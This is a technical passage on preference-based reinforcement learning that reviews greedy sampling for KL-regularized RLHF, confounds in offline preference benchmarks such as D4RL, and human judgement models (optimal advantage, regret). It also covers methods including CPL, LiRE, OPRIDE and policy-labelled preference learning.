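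Theorists usually deal with narrowness through *optimism*, a bonus for uncertain answers that encourages the policy to try them. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (October 2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues proved that no bonus is necessary if the objective includes a KL penalty. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the starting model, and has the two compared. It then refits the reward to all the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that maximises that reward minus the KL penalty. They call this *greedy sampling* because it treats the estimated reward as correct.

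The proof relies on the form of the best policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}$ with $\eta=1/\beta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$e^{-\eta}\ \le\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ \le\ e^{\eta}$$

No estimate of the reward, however wrong, can make the policy abandon an answer that the starting model writes, or write one that the starting model never does. If the reward class is finite and contains the true reward, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

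$$e^{\eta}\,d\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|\,T/\delta)$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of rewards in the class and $d$, the eluder dimension, measures how often a new pair can still be surprising. The total grows only logarithmically, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences that no scores can represent.

They also show that the greedy method works on a fixed dataset. A shortfall of at most $\epsilon$ requires no more than

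$$m=\frac{6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

comparisons, where $C$ is now the largest ratio between the probability that the starting model writes a given pair of answers and that pair's frequency in the data. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, which has no KL penalty and no comparisons with the best answer. If the starting model wrote that answer at all, $C$ would be infinite.

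The factor $e^\eta$ limits the practical value of these guarantees. At $\eta=1$, the factor $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$ is about 120. At $\eta=10$, which corresponds to $\beta=0.1$, it is nearly 80 billion. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used $\eta=1$ and six possible answers, greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism.

Drawing one answer in each pair from the starting model helps keep the comparisons varied. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, half of the pairs contain two different answers even when the current policy writes A 98 per cent of the time. But an answer that the starting model never writes will not appear in any pair, and the KL penalty keeps it out of the final policy even if people would have liked it best.

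## What offline control datasets reveal about the source policy

Collecting comparisons of new behavior requires running the current policy, which can be slow or dangerous on a real robot. Offline preference learning for control instead uses a fixed set of recordings. A judge compares segments of the recordings, and the method learns both the reward and the final policy from the same set. Researchers usually measure success by how well the final policy performs. A high score may mean that the inferred reward is right, but it may also reflect the skill of the policy that made the recordings.

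### How the benchmarks are built

Many benchmarks use D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. It includes recordings of simulated robots, such as Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah, at several levels of skill. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-expert" data combine the medium and expert levels. "Medium-replay" data were recorded while a policy was learning, so they come from many successive versions of that policy.

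To turn such recordings into a preference benchmark, researchers hide the rewards, cut the recordings into segments of perhaps 25 or 50 steps, and pair the segments. A script usually labels each pair by adding up the hidden rewards and marking the segment with the higher total as preferred. Researchers then train a reward model on these labels, use it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and train a policy on the relabeled recordings with an offline algorithm.

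The source policy determines what can be learned from the pairs. Random data mostly pair one failure with another, so the labels give little information about good behaviour. Expert data pair recordings of nearly equal quality, which a script that allows ties will often label as equal. If medium and expert recordings are equally common, half of all random pairs compare one level with the other, and those labels are easy to predict. Replay data cover a range of skill, including intermediate behaviour that links the worst to the best.

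Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, built a lopsided mix of trajectories for a simulated robot arm. Of the 1,000 trajectories for each task, 50 come from a competent hand-written controller with some noise. In the other 950, a random action replaces the controller's action four times in five. About 90 per cent of random pairs would contain none of the 50 better trajectories, and a set of ten random pairs would miss them all 36 per cent of the time.

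### Good scores without a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether learning from the usual datasets requires a correct reward. They took 17 D4RL datasets and replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. Neither replacement distinguishes better steps from worse ones. The table shows some scores for one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs. Scores are comparable only within a task.

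| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the medium data for both robots, policies trained with uninformative rewards did about as well as those trained with the true reward. In the maze, policies trained with uninformative rewards did worse than a random policy. The maze recordings show a ball travelling to randomly chosen places, so copying them does not lead to any particular goal.

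AWR's formula explains much of this. The algorithm imitates recorded actions, giving each one the weight

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{R-V(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the expected total from that state, and $\beta$ here sets how selective the imitation is. With zero rewards, every weight is 1 and AWR simply copies the source. A constant positive reward makes $R$ larger in longer runs. Hopper's runs end when it falls, so the constant rewards staying upright, which probably explains why the average reward beat zero by 130 to 29 on the random data. HalfCheetah's runs all last 1,000 steps, and there the two gave nearly the same score.

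Whether learning from a dataset requires the true reward also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah's replay data, AWR scored 4,138 with the true reward and 3,830 with a reward of zero. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, scored 5,603 with the true reward and −512 with zero.

These checks change how to interpret results for learned rewards. Shin and colleagues also proposed a method, OPRL, that picks recorded pairs on which several reward models disagree. They scaled its scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. On Hopper's medium data, OPRL reached 94, but the constant reward gets 104 on the same scale. In the medium maze, OPRL reached 86 after 15 comparisons, while zero rewards would get −11. The learned reward clearly matters in the maze, but the Hopper score isn't evidence that it matters there.

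The best evidence of this kind comes from training policies for different goals on the same recordings. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs, each 200 steps long, of a cart with a pole hinged to it. In the recordings, the pole was balanced for an average of 23 steps per run, swung clockwise for 71 and swung anticlockwise for 72. Policies trained on preferences for each behaviour performed it for 111, 128 and 190 steps, respectively. The source policy's skill cannot explain success at swinging the pole in both directions, because the recordings were the same and only the preferences differed.

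### Why recordings can replace a reward

Some policies trained with a wrong reward perform better than the source policy, so copying the source cannot explain every success. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms to find out why. The three wrong rewards they used were zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

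Li and colleagues' explanation combines two factors. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about behaviour missing from the data, so they favour policies that can stay within the recorded states and actions for a long time, which they call the *survival instinct*. In many datasets, doing so also happens to require good behaviour, which they call a *positive data bias*.

This can outweigh even a reversed reward. Suppose a run can last 100 steps, and the reversed reward is −0.8 per step for skilled running and −0.5 for clumsy running. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst reward, −1, for every step after a recording stops. A clumsy run that ends in a fall after 20 steps is then worth $-10-80=-90$, while a skilled run that lasts all 100 steps is worth −80. The algorithm chooses the skilled run, although the reward penalises each of its steps more heavily. If both runs lasted 100 steps, the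 clumsy one would be worth −50 and the algorithm would choose it instead.

In experiments on Hopper and Walker2d datasets where longer runs had higher returns, the two algorithms with the strongest guarantees of pessimism generally did well with wrong rewards, sometimes better than with the true one. On HalfCheetah datasets, where runs did not differ in length, training with wrong rewards did no better than imitation in most cases. Expert data were an exception, because a policy can stay within the recorded behavior only by acting like an expert.

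Before training on wrong rewards in Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the entries that mark a fall. With those entries, an algorithm would normally count the reward after a fall as zero, so falling would score better than staying upright whenever the other rewards were negative.

Wrong rewards did more harm when the data came from many policies. In the Hopper and Walker2d replay data, a learned policy can stay close to the recorded behaviour in several ways, some of them bad, and training with wrong rewards generally gave worse results than training with the true reward. This complicates the usual advice to collect broad data. Broad coverage makes a better policy possible if the reward is right, but it also means a wrong reward can lead to more kinds of bad behaviour.

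Li and colleagues propose measuring the bias of a dataset by

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\}}$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three policies gets 60, the bias is 2.5. If that policy gets nothing, the bias is 1, and if it matches the best return, the bias is infinite. The figure depends on the algorithm used to train the policies, so it does not describe the recordings alone.

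The bias can also be harmful, because even the correct reward may fail to produce a good policy if the recordings are skewed toward behaviour that the user does not want. The quality of the final policy therefore does not show whether the reward was correct.

### Recordings that need a better reward

Because of these findings, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced new datasets on which reward quality should matter more. Most of its experiments use recordings of policies in training on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

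On some of these tasks the reward clearly matters. When the task was to press a button behind a wall, a policy trained on a standard reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for one trained on the true reward. On opening a drawer, the policy trained on the standard model succeeded 96 per cent of the time, so that task can hardly distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one. The failures also can't fully replace a test with zero rewards, because a misleading learned reward can do more damage than no reward.

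Their method, LiRE, inserts each new segment into a ranked list instead of drawing separate pairs. The judge first compares the segment with one near the middle of the list, then with one in the upper or lower half, and so on until the segment has a place. Five hundred comparisons rank only about 237 segments, whereas separate pairs could include 1,000. But the lists imply the verdicts for about 5,700 pairs, and these connect the segments much better. This inference assumes that preferences are transitive, so a segment that beats the second-best also beats the third-best.

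LiRE also replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts that segment $A$ beats segment $B$ with probability $r(A)/(r(A)+r(B))$, where $r$ is a segment's total reward and must be positive. This spreads out the rewards of the best segments. On a box-closing task with 500 comparisons, the success rate was 10 per cent with the standard method, 23 per cent with the lists alone, and 52 per cent with both changes. When the reward models trained for longer, the figures were 32, 83 and 77 per cent. Most of the gain on this task after longer training therefore came from the choice of pairs, with the same data source throughout.

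### Methods that rely on the source

Newer methods are designed to protect the policy being trained from errors in the learned reward. The following three do not require a record of which policy produced each segment, so they account for the source policy only indirectly.

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses mistakes in joining recordings together. Suppose one recorded run goes from state 1 through 3 to 5, another goes from 1 through 4 to 6, and a third starts elsewhere and goes through 4 to 5. An ordinary offline algorithm can combine the last two into a route that nobody recorded, from 1 through 4 to 5. If the learned reward for the step from 4 to 5 is 3 when the true reward is 2, the combined route may look better than the recorded route through 3 when it is worse.

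Their method, DTR, trains the policy with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\hat a)]$$

The imitation term trains the policy to reproduce recorded actions according to the return the whole trajectory went on to achieve. The second term favours actions $\hat a$ with a high estimated value $Q$, which allows new combinations. The weight $\lambda$ starts near zero and grows during training. Tu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on public datasets. But the protection comes from staying close to good recordings. A high score with DTR therefore depends more on the source and is weaker evidence that the reward is right.

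*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does not use a reward model. It gives every step of a preferred trajectory a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected one −1. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains on these labels and supplies the pessimism. If no state-action pair occurs twice, these labels fit the preferences better than any others between −1 and 1, because they maximize the gap between the two trajectories' total rewards.

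The labels depend heavily on the mix of source policies. A middling trajectory might always beat a weak policy's trajectories and always lose to a strong one's. Its average label would then be +0.8 if 90 per cent of its opponents were weak and −0.8 if 90 per cent were strong. This average is the weighted Borda count from the earlier discussion of disagreeing raters, on a different scale. The method performed about as well as training on true rewards in many tests, but those tests used D4RL, where training on constant rewards can work as well.

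Yang and colleagues' method, OPRIDE, tries to get more out of very few comparisons. It trains two reward models and a value function for each, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and picks the pair of trajectories $A$ and $B$ that maximises

$$\big|\big(V_1(A)-V_2(A)\big)-\big(V_1(B)-V_2(B)\big)\big|$$

Suppose $V_1$ gives $A$ and $B$ values of 10 and 4, and $V_2$ gives them 5 and 9. $V_1$ rates $A$ 6 higher than $B$, and $V_2$ rates it 4 lower, so the result is 10. The verdict will support one model over the other. OPRIDE also puts less weight on future rewards at the 30 per cent of steps where the value estimates disagree most. It lowers the discount factor there from 0.99 to 0.7, which shortens the effective planning horizon from about 100 steps to about three.

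Yang and colleagues included the uninformative controls that many papers lack. The table lists them alongside OPRL, the Preference Transformer (a reward model that reads a segment as a sequence) and OPRIDE, each with ten comparisons. Scores are normalised returns.

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | OPRL | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing coffee | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
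| Disassembling | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| Hammering | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| Pushing | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Pushing past a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweeping | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE's advantage on the coffee-pushing and sweeping tasks is too large for the controls to explain. On the plain pushing task, its score is indistinguishable from the score with zero rewards, and a separate test of OPRIDE with 10 comparisons scored only 50.9. With 20 comparisons it reached 76.8, so the preference labels help on that task once there are enough of them.

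The older methods, OPRL and the Preference Transformer, look worse, since zero rewards beat both on six of the seven tasks. Comparing OPRIDE with only these two methods would have hidden how little they had learned. However, some of this gap may come from the training algorithm. According to the main text, all rewards were used with the same algorithm, but according to the appendix, the controls used Li and colleagues' original code.

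### Changing only the source

D4RL deliberately varies the skill of the source policy while keeping the robot and the goal the same. With all rewards set to zero, AWR scored −48 on HalfCheetah's random data and 3,898 on its medium data, so the reward contributed nothing to the difference. More skill did not always raise the score. On expert data, AWR scored 493 with zero rewards and only 468 with the true reward, perhaps because a narrow set of recordings contains few examples of recovering from mistakes.

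Choi and colleagues ran a rarer kind of experiment, in which the source policy varies and the reward comes from preferences. For two tasks, they recorded data from policies still in training (replay data) and from an expert with added noise. The table shows success rates after 1,000 comparisons. DPPO trains a policy directly on comparisons.

| Task and source | True reward | Standard reward model | DPPO | LiRE |
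|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, replay | 93% | 17% | 9% | 89% |
| Closing a box, noisy expert | 65% | 14% | 43% | 28% |
| Sweeping, replay | 98% | 91% | 9% | 76% |
| Sweeping, noisy expert | 85% | 50% | 14% | 73% |

On the box-closing task, LiRE does much better than DPPO with replay data but worse with the noisy expert's data. A ranking of methods on one data source may not hold on another. The cause is less clear, because the two sources differ in variety as well as skill, and results differ between them even with the true reward. Cho and colleagues' Meta-World experiments with homogeneous and heterogeneous data, covered later, examine the mix of data more directly.

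Differences between papers are much weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that wrong rewards did worse in their tests than in Li and colleagues' because competent trajectories made up only 5 per cent of their data but all of Li and colleagues'. This is plausible, but the two projects also used different numbers of trajectories (1,000 and 110 per task) and different amounts of noise.

### Scripted judges

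With a scripted judge, researchers can easily repeat an experiment with thousands of comparisons and check the result against the true reward. Such benchmarks are well suited to studying how the choice of pairs, the coverage of the recordings and the training algorithm affect the final policy. They are less informative about human preferences, because the script applies the exact reward without error. Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30 per cent of the judgements at random and found LiRE fairly robust, but people's mistakes are seldom random.

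The tests with people are small but encouraging. Shin and colleagues had six people teach a goal in the medium maze. OPRL learned separately from each person's 15 judgments, and its policies scored 117 on average, compared with 135 for policies trained on the true reward and 35 for those trained on zero rewards. Yang and colleagues had 15 people compare clips from five Atari video games, 50 pairs per person for each game, and OPRIDE beat the four other methods in every game.

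None of these tests examined whether people judge a segment differently depending on the policy that produced it. A script cannot judge segments this way, because it only adds up the rewards in the segment, whether they came from a skilled policy that had bad luck or a clumsy one that had good luck.

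## When a weak policy's mistakes are taken for chance

A person who watches a robot step onto a narrow bridge may, unlike a scripted judge, think about what comes next, which depends on how well the robot's policy can cross bridges. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what a verdict on a segment measures, and only one depends on the policy that generated the segment. If raters judge in that way, pooling segments from good and bad policies can reverse what a program learns.

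### Three accounts of a verdict

Each account gives every segment a score and puts the difference between two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total future reward that optimal play can expect from state $s$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total after taking action $a$ there and then playing optimally, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ the expected total after taking the same action and then continuing with the behaviour policy $\mu$. The three scores are

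$$\text{sum of rewards}=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$$

$$\text{optimal advantage}=\sum_t\big[Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big]$$

$$\text{negative regret}=\sum_t\big[Q^\mu(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big]$$

Suppose a robot comes to a fork and can take a bridge or a road. A skilled policy that takes the bridge goes on to earn 20 points, while a clumsy one falls off halfway and earns 5. On the road, both earn 10. The step at the fork earns nothing itself, and the clip shows only that step.

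| Step shown | Sum of rewards | Optimal advantage | Negative regret, skilled policy | Negative regret, clumsy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onto the bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| Onto the road | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A rater who adds up rewards has no preference between the clips. One who judges by optimal advantage prefers the bridge, whichever policy made the recording. One who judges by regret prefers the bridge if the skilled policy made the recording and the road if the clumsy one did.

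The last two scores differ by $Q^\mu-Q^*$, which is what the behaviour policy will lose through its later mistakes. For the clumsy robot on the bridge, the difference is −15. If the behaviour policy is optimal, the difference is zero and the two accounts agree.

Under all three accounts, the behaviour policy affects which clips exist, but it affects the verdict on a given clip only under regret. Importance weights cannot correct for the effect on verdicts, because their derivation assumes that a judge gives the same verdict on the same pair whichever policy produced it.

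The term "regret" is confusing because the literature uses it for two different quantities. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed optimal advantage as a model of human judgement and called its negative "regret". Cho and colleagues reserve "regret" for a quantity that includes the behaviour policy, and point out that it differs from negated optimal advantage.

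### Which account fits people better

Comparing clips by their sum of rewards can produce strange rankings. Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the scrape lowers the second clip's sum, while the crash happens too late to be counted in the first.

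Optimal advantage avoids this. When actions have predictable results, a segment's optimal advantage equals the sum of its rewards plus the change in $V^*$ from its first state to its last. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. A segment with two steps towards the goal and a segment with two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, but their optimal advantages are 0 and −4.

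The accounts also differ in how they treat luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, while a gamble has equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A rater who always picks the higher reward ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. A program cannot learn whether to gamble from these rankings, however many it collects. A rater who judges by optimal advantage prefers the gamble if the prize is 11, even when the gamble loses, and prefers the safe action if the prize is 9.

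To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move carries a small penalty that depends on the road. They taught people the rules and had each person compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding those who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

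Optimal advantage predicted the verdicts better, with a log-loss of 0.57 on held-out verdicts, compared with 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.69 for a coin toss. Both models' losses are fairly high, partly because people could answer that two segments were the same, and no model can score below 0.69 on that answer. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

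The choice of pairs affected the two models differently. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the sum-of-rewards model. Without that batch, the sum-of-rewards model produced a policy that did worse than random moves. With both batches and plenty of judgments, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the optimal-advantage model did so more often when there were fewer judgments.

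This is good evidence against the sum of rewards, at least for one simple game with trained raters, but it is little help in judging the other two accounts. The van always went where the driver sent it, so the study could not show whether people allow for luck. Knox and colleagues also calculated the value of each position under optimal play, so the results do not show whether people take a clumsy driver's future mistakes into account.

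### Why the wrong account often works

Most programs still assume that raters add up rewards. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), this assumption remains appealing because it simplifies learning a reward function and because so much research builds on it. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when such a program learns from people who judge by optimal advantage instead.

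The program fits a function of states and actions whose sums explain the verdicts. The function it finds is the optimal advantage, which it then uses as a reward. Using the advantage this way does no harm if the function is exact. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and the advantage of every other action is negative, so a policy maximises its total by always taking the best action. The optimal policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount on future rewards. Learning is also easier, because the immediate reward identifies the best action.

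Comparisons between segments of equal length do not fix the overall level of an estimated advantage, so the estimate can be too high or too low everywhere. If it is 0.1 too high, the robot can collect 0.1 per step forever by going in circles, so it never finishes. If it is 0.1 too low, every step lowers the robot's total, and the robot tries to end the run even in a task that should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks. They compared using the estimate as a reward with taking the action that had the highest estimate in each state. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better method was the one predicted by the bias for or against finishing. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of an episode reduced the bias but did not remove it.

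The success of programs that assume people judge by the sum of rewards is therefore weak evidence that they do. But the same argument does not show that a program will work if raters judge by regret. If the clumsy policy made every recording, the highest-scoring action in each state is the best one for a robot that will be clumsy afterwards. At the fork, that action is taking the road. A policy that always chose such actions would be at least as good as the clumsy one, but could be far from optimal.

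### Contrastive Preference Learning

If verdicts reveal the optimal advantage, a program can skip the reward and learn the policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this with a method known as CPL. They assume that the optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions, whose strength is $\alpha$. The optimal advantage $A^*$, redefined to include the bonus, then has a simple relation to the optimal policy:

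$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big)\Big]$$

where $+$ marks the preferred segment, $-$ the rejected one, and $\gamma$ is the discount. For example, let $\alpha=\gamma=1$ and suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected segment 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.2 and 0.05, so the predicted chance of the recorded verdict is $0.2/(0.2+0.05)$, or 80 per cent.

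Unlike DPO, CPL can handle robot clips with different start and end states, because it assumes that the rater's score already includes the change in value. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if the data is unlimited and the verdicts follow the optimal advantage. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. They therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number between 0 and 1, which favours policies that give the recorded actions higher probability.

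Tests of CPL on six robot-arm tasks used 64-step segments from policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two segments, and the robot's state as input, CPL outperformed earlier methods on five tasks. But the labels came from a fully successful policy's estimates of the optimal advantage, so they fitted CPL's assumption by design. The policies that produced the segments were also similarly skilled.

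Results with human verdicts were mixed. CPL scored 109 against the Preference Transformer's 87 on a Hopper dataset that combines medium and expert recordings, but 48 against 77 on Walker2d replay data. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the optimal-advantage account fitted the Walker2d verdicts badly because a single person had produced them by following planned rules. The variety of policies in replay data could be another reason, although CPL did well on the Hopper data, which also mixed policies of different skill.

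CPL's score for an action represents $Q^*-V^*$, the value of taking that action and then playing optimally, minus the value of playing optimally from the start. CPL therefore scores every segment as though optimal play followed, and its loss does not include the behaviour policy that produced the segment. This is correct if raters judge actions against the best possible play, but wrong if their judgments reflect what the behaviour policy did next.

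### A clumsy robot or a windy bridge

Cho and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with two situations that a good policy and a weak one would rank in opposite orders. The fork has the same structure. Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons are between two runs of the clumsy policy and 20 per cent are between two runs of the skilled policy. The clips end at the fork, but the raters know how each run turned out and always prefer the one that earned more.

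The bridge wins by 20 points to 10 in the skilled policy's comparisons, but the road wins by 10 to 5 in the clumsy policy's. The pooled data favour the road four to one, so a Bradley–Terry fit scores the road $\log4\approx1.39$ higher. A policy trained on that score takes the road and earns 10, although it could have learned to earn 20 on the bridge.

Now suppose a program assumes that optimal play produced all the recordings. It has to explain why the bridge led to 20 points in some runs and only 5 in others. If the policy was always the same, the difference must come from the environment, such as gusts of wind that blow the robot off four times in five. The bridge would then be worth

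$$0.2\times20+0.8\times5=8$$

points on average, less than the 10 points from the road. The program has mistaken the clumsy policy's falls for bad luck, which is the likelihood mismatch that Cho and colleagues describe.

The program's conclusion would be right if the bridge were windy and even a skilled robot fell off four times in five. A single skilled policy would then produce the same pooled record, and the road would be the better choice. More comparisons in the same proportions could not show whether the bridge is calm or windy, but recording which policy produced each run could. The skilled policy earns 20 on every run if the bridge is calm, but only 5 on most runs if it is windy.

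Separating the comparisons by source removes the contradiction, since each policy's comparisons are consistent, but it does not by itself show which choice is better under good play. The clumsy policy's comparisons always favour the road, which is correct for a robot that will remain clumsy. A program trained only on those comparisons would still learn to avoid the bridge. Besides the source of each comparison, the program needs information about how that source's play differs from good play, which is why Cho and colleagues include the source's action probabilities in their training loss.

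### When the mismatch can occur

The mismatch occurs only if raters' judgements reflect what the behaviour policy does after each step. A rater who judges each step against the best possible play prefers the bridge in every comparison, including those from the clumsy policy. Pooling the comparisons then does no harm, and CPL's assumption is correct.

For this problem to occur, the clips must also leave out the later play. If they showed the whole run, a model could learn that the clumsy robot lost points because it misstepped on the bridge, and that stepping onto the bridge was a good choice. The problem comes from judging a run by its result but training on only its beginning.

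In text generation, the environment adds no randomness. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that likelihood mismatch from uncertain transitions does not arise there. When the comparison is between whole answers to a single prompt, no further actions follow either. If we treat each answer as one action, all three scores give the same differences between answers.

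Kim and colleagues nevertheless argue that DPO can fail because of likelihood mismatch when other policies wrote the compared answers. Their argument can make sense for unfinished text. At the fork, a program told that there is no wind still has a record that favours the road four to one. It can no longer wrongly attribute that record to chance in the environment, but this doesn't correct the ranking, because a Bradley–Terry fit will still count the minority verdicts as rater error and score the road higher.

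Kim and colleagues give an example of judgements that clearly depend on what happens later. To grade an unfinished solution to a mathematics problem, some programs have a language model complete it several times and count how often the final answer is right. Suppose a strong model succeeds 90 per cent of the time from a half-finished algebraic proof, and a weak one 20 per cent. From a half-finished search by trial and error, both models succeed half the time. Grading with the weak model therefore ranks trial and error above algebra, and grading with the strong model reverses the order, although the text is identical.

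### What raters know or imagine

The case for the mismatch is less certain with human raters. The people who judged Hopper saw clips of one or two seconds and did not see how the run continued. In such a set-up, a policy's mistakes after the clip ends can affect the rater's judgment only if the rater anticipates them.

Kim and colleagues argue that people do anticipate what comes next, citing psychological research on how people imagine future events and compare what happened with what might have happened. In their example, a rater prefers an unfinished segment when they expect it to end well, and may reject it when they expect it to end badly. This is plausible, but the rater may imagine a different future from the one the behaviour policy would produce.

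A rater who imagines a competent robot crossing the bridge will judge by optimal advantage. A second rater, who has just watched the robot fall off twenty times, may expect another fall and will judge by something close to regret. A third rater may imagine steering the robot, and will then judge according to their own skill. A source label corrects only the second rater's judgments, because it records the policy that acted, not the one the rater had in mind.

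The instructions may affect the comparisons as much as the choice of rater does. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. A developer could ask raters which robot made the better choice, without revealing how either run ended. If raters follow that instruction, the clumsy policy's later falls should affect their answers less.

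A direct test would show two groups the same clip of a robot stepping onto the bridge, and tell one group that an expert controls it and the other that a beginner does. If the groups judged the clip differently, that would support the regret account in a way the delivery game cannot. The mismatch is a clear risk when raters know the results or a model completes the text, but it is still a hypothesis for people judging short clips from unknown policies.

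## Labelling each trajectory with its source policy

Cho and colleagues respond to likelihood mismatch by labelling every segment with the probabilities that the behaviour policy gave to the segment's actions. Their method, *policy-labelled preference learning* (PPL), uses these probabilities in the training loss. Like CPL, it trains a policy directly on comparisons. But it assumes that raters judge by regret, so a segment's score depends on what the behaviour policy would have done next.

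Regret is a difference in expected reward, but PPL never learns a reward. It can still use regret because of a theorem about how much expected reward an agent loses by following the wrong policy.

### The cost of following the behaviour policy

PPL and CPL both assume that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ maximises reward plus a bonus of strength $\alpha$ for varied actions. The values below include this bonus, so $Q^*(s,a)=V^*(s)+\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$.

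Suppose a robot in state $s$ chooses one action with the behaviour policy $\mu$ and plays optimally afterwards. Its expected value, including the bonus for that step, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\mu(a\mid s)\big]=V^*(s)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Choosing one action with $\mu$ therefore costs $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. A robot that keeps following $\mu$ pays this cost at every later step. Adding up the costs gives what Cho and colleagues call the *policy deviation theorem*:

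$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^\mu(s,a)=\alpha D_\mu(s,a),\qquad D_\mu(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{l\ge1}\gamma^l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $s_l$ is the state $l$ steps later and $\gamma$ is the discount.

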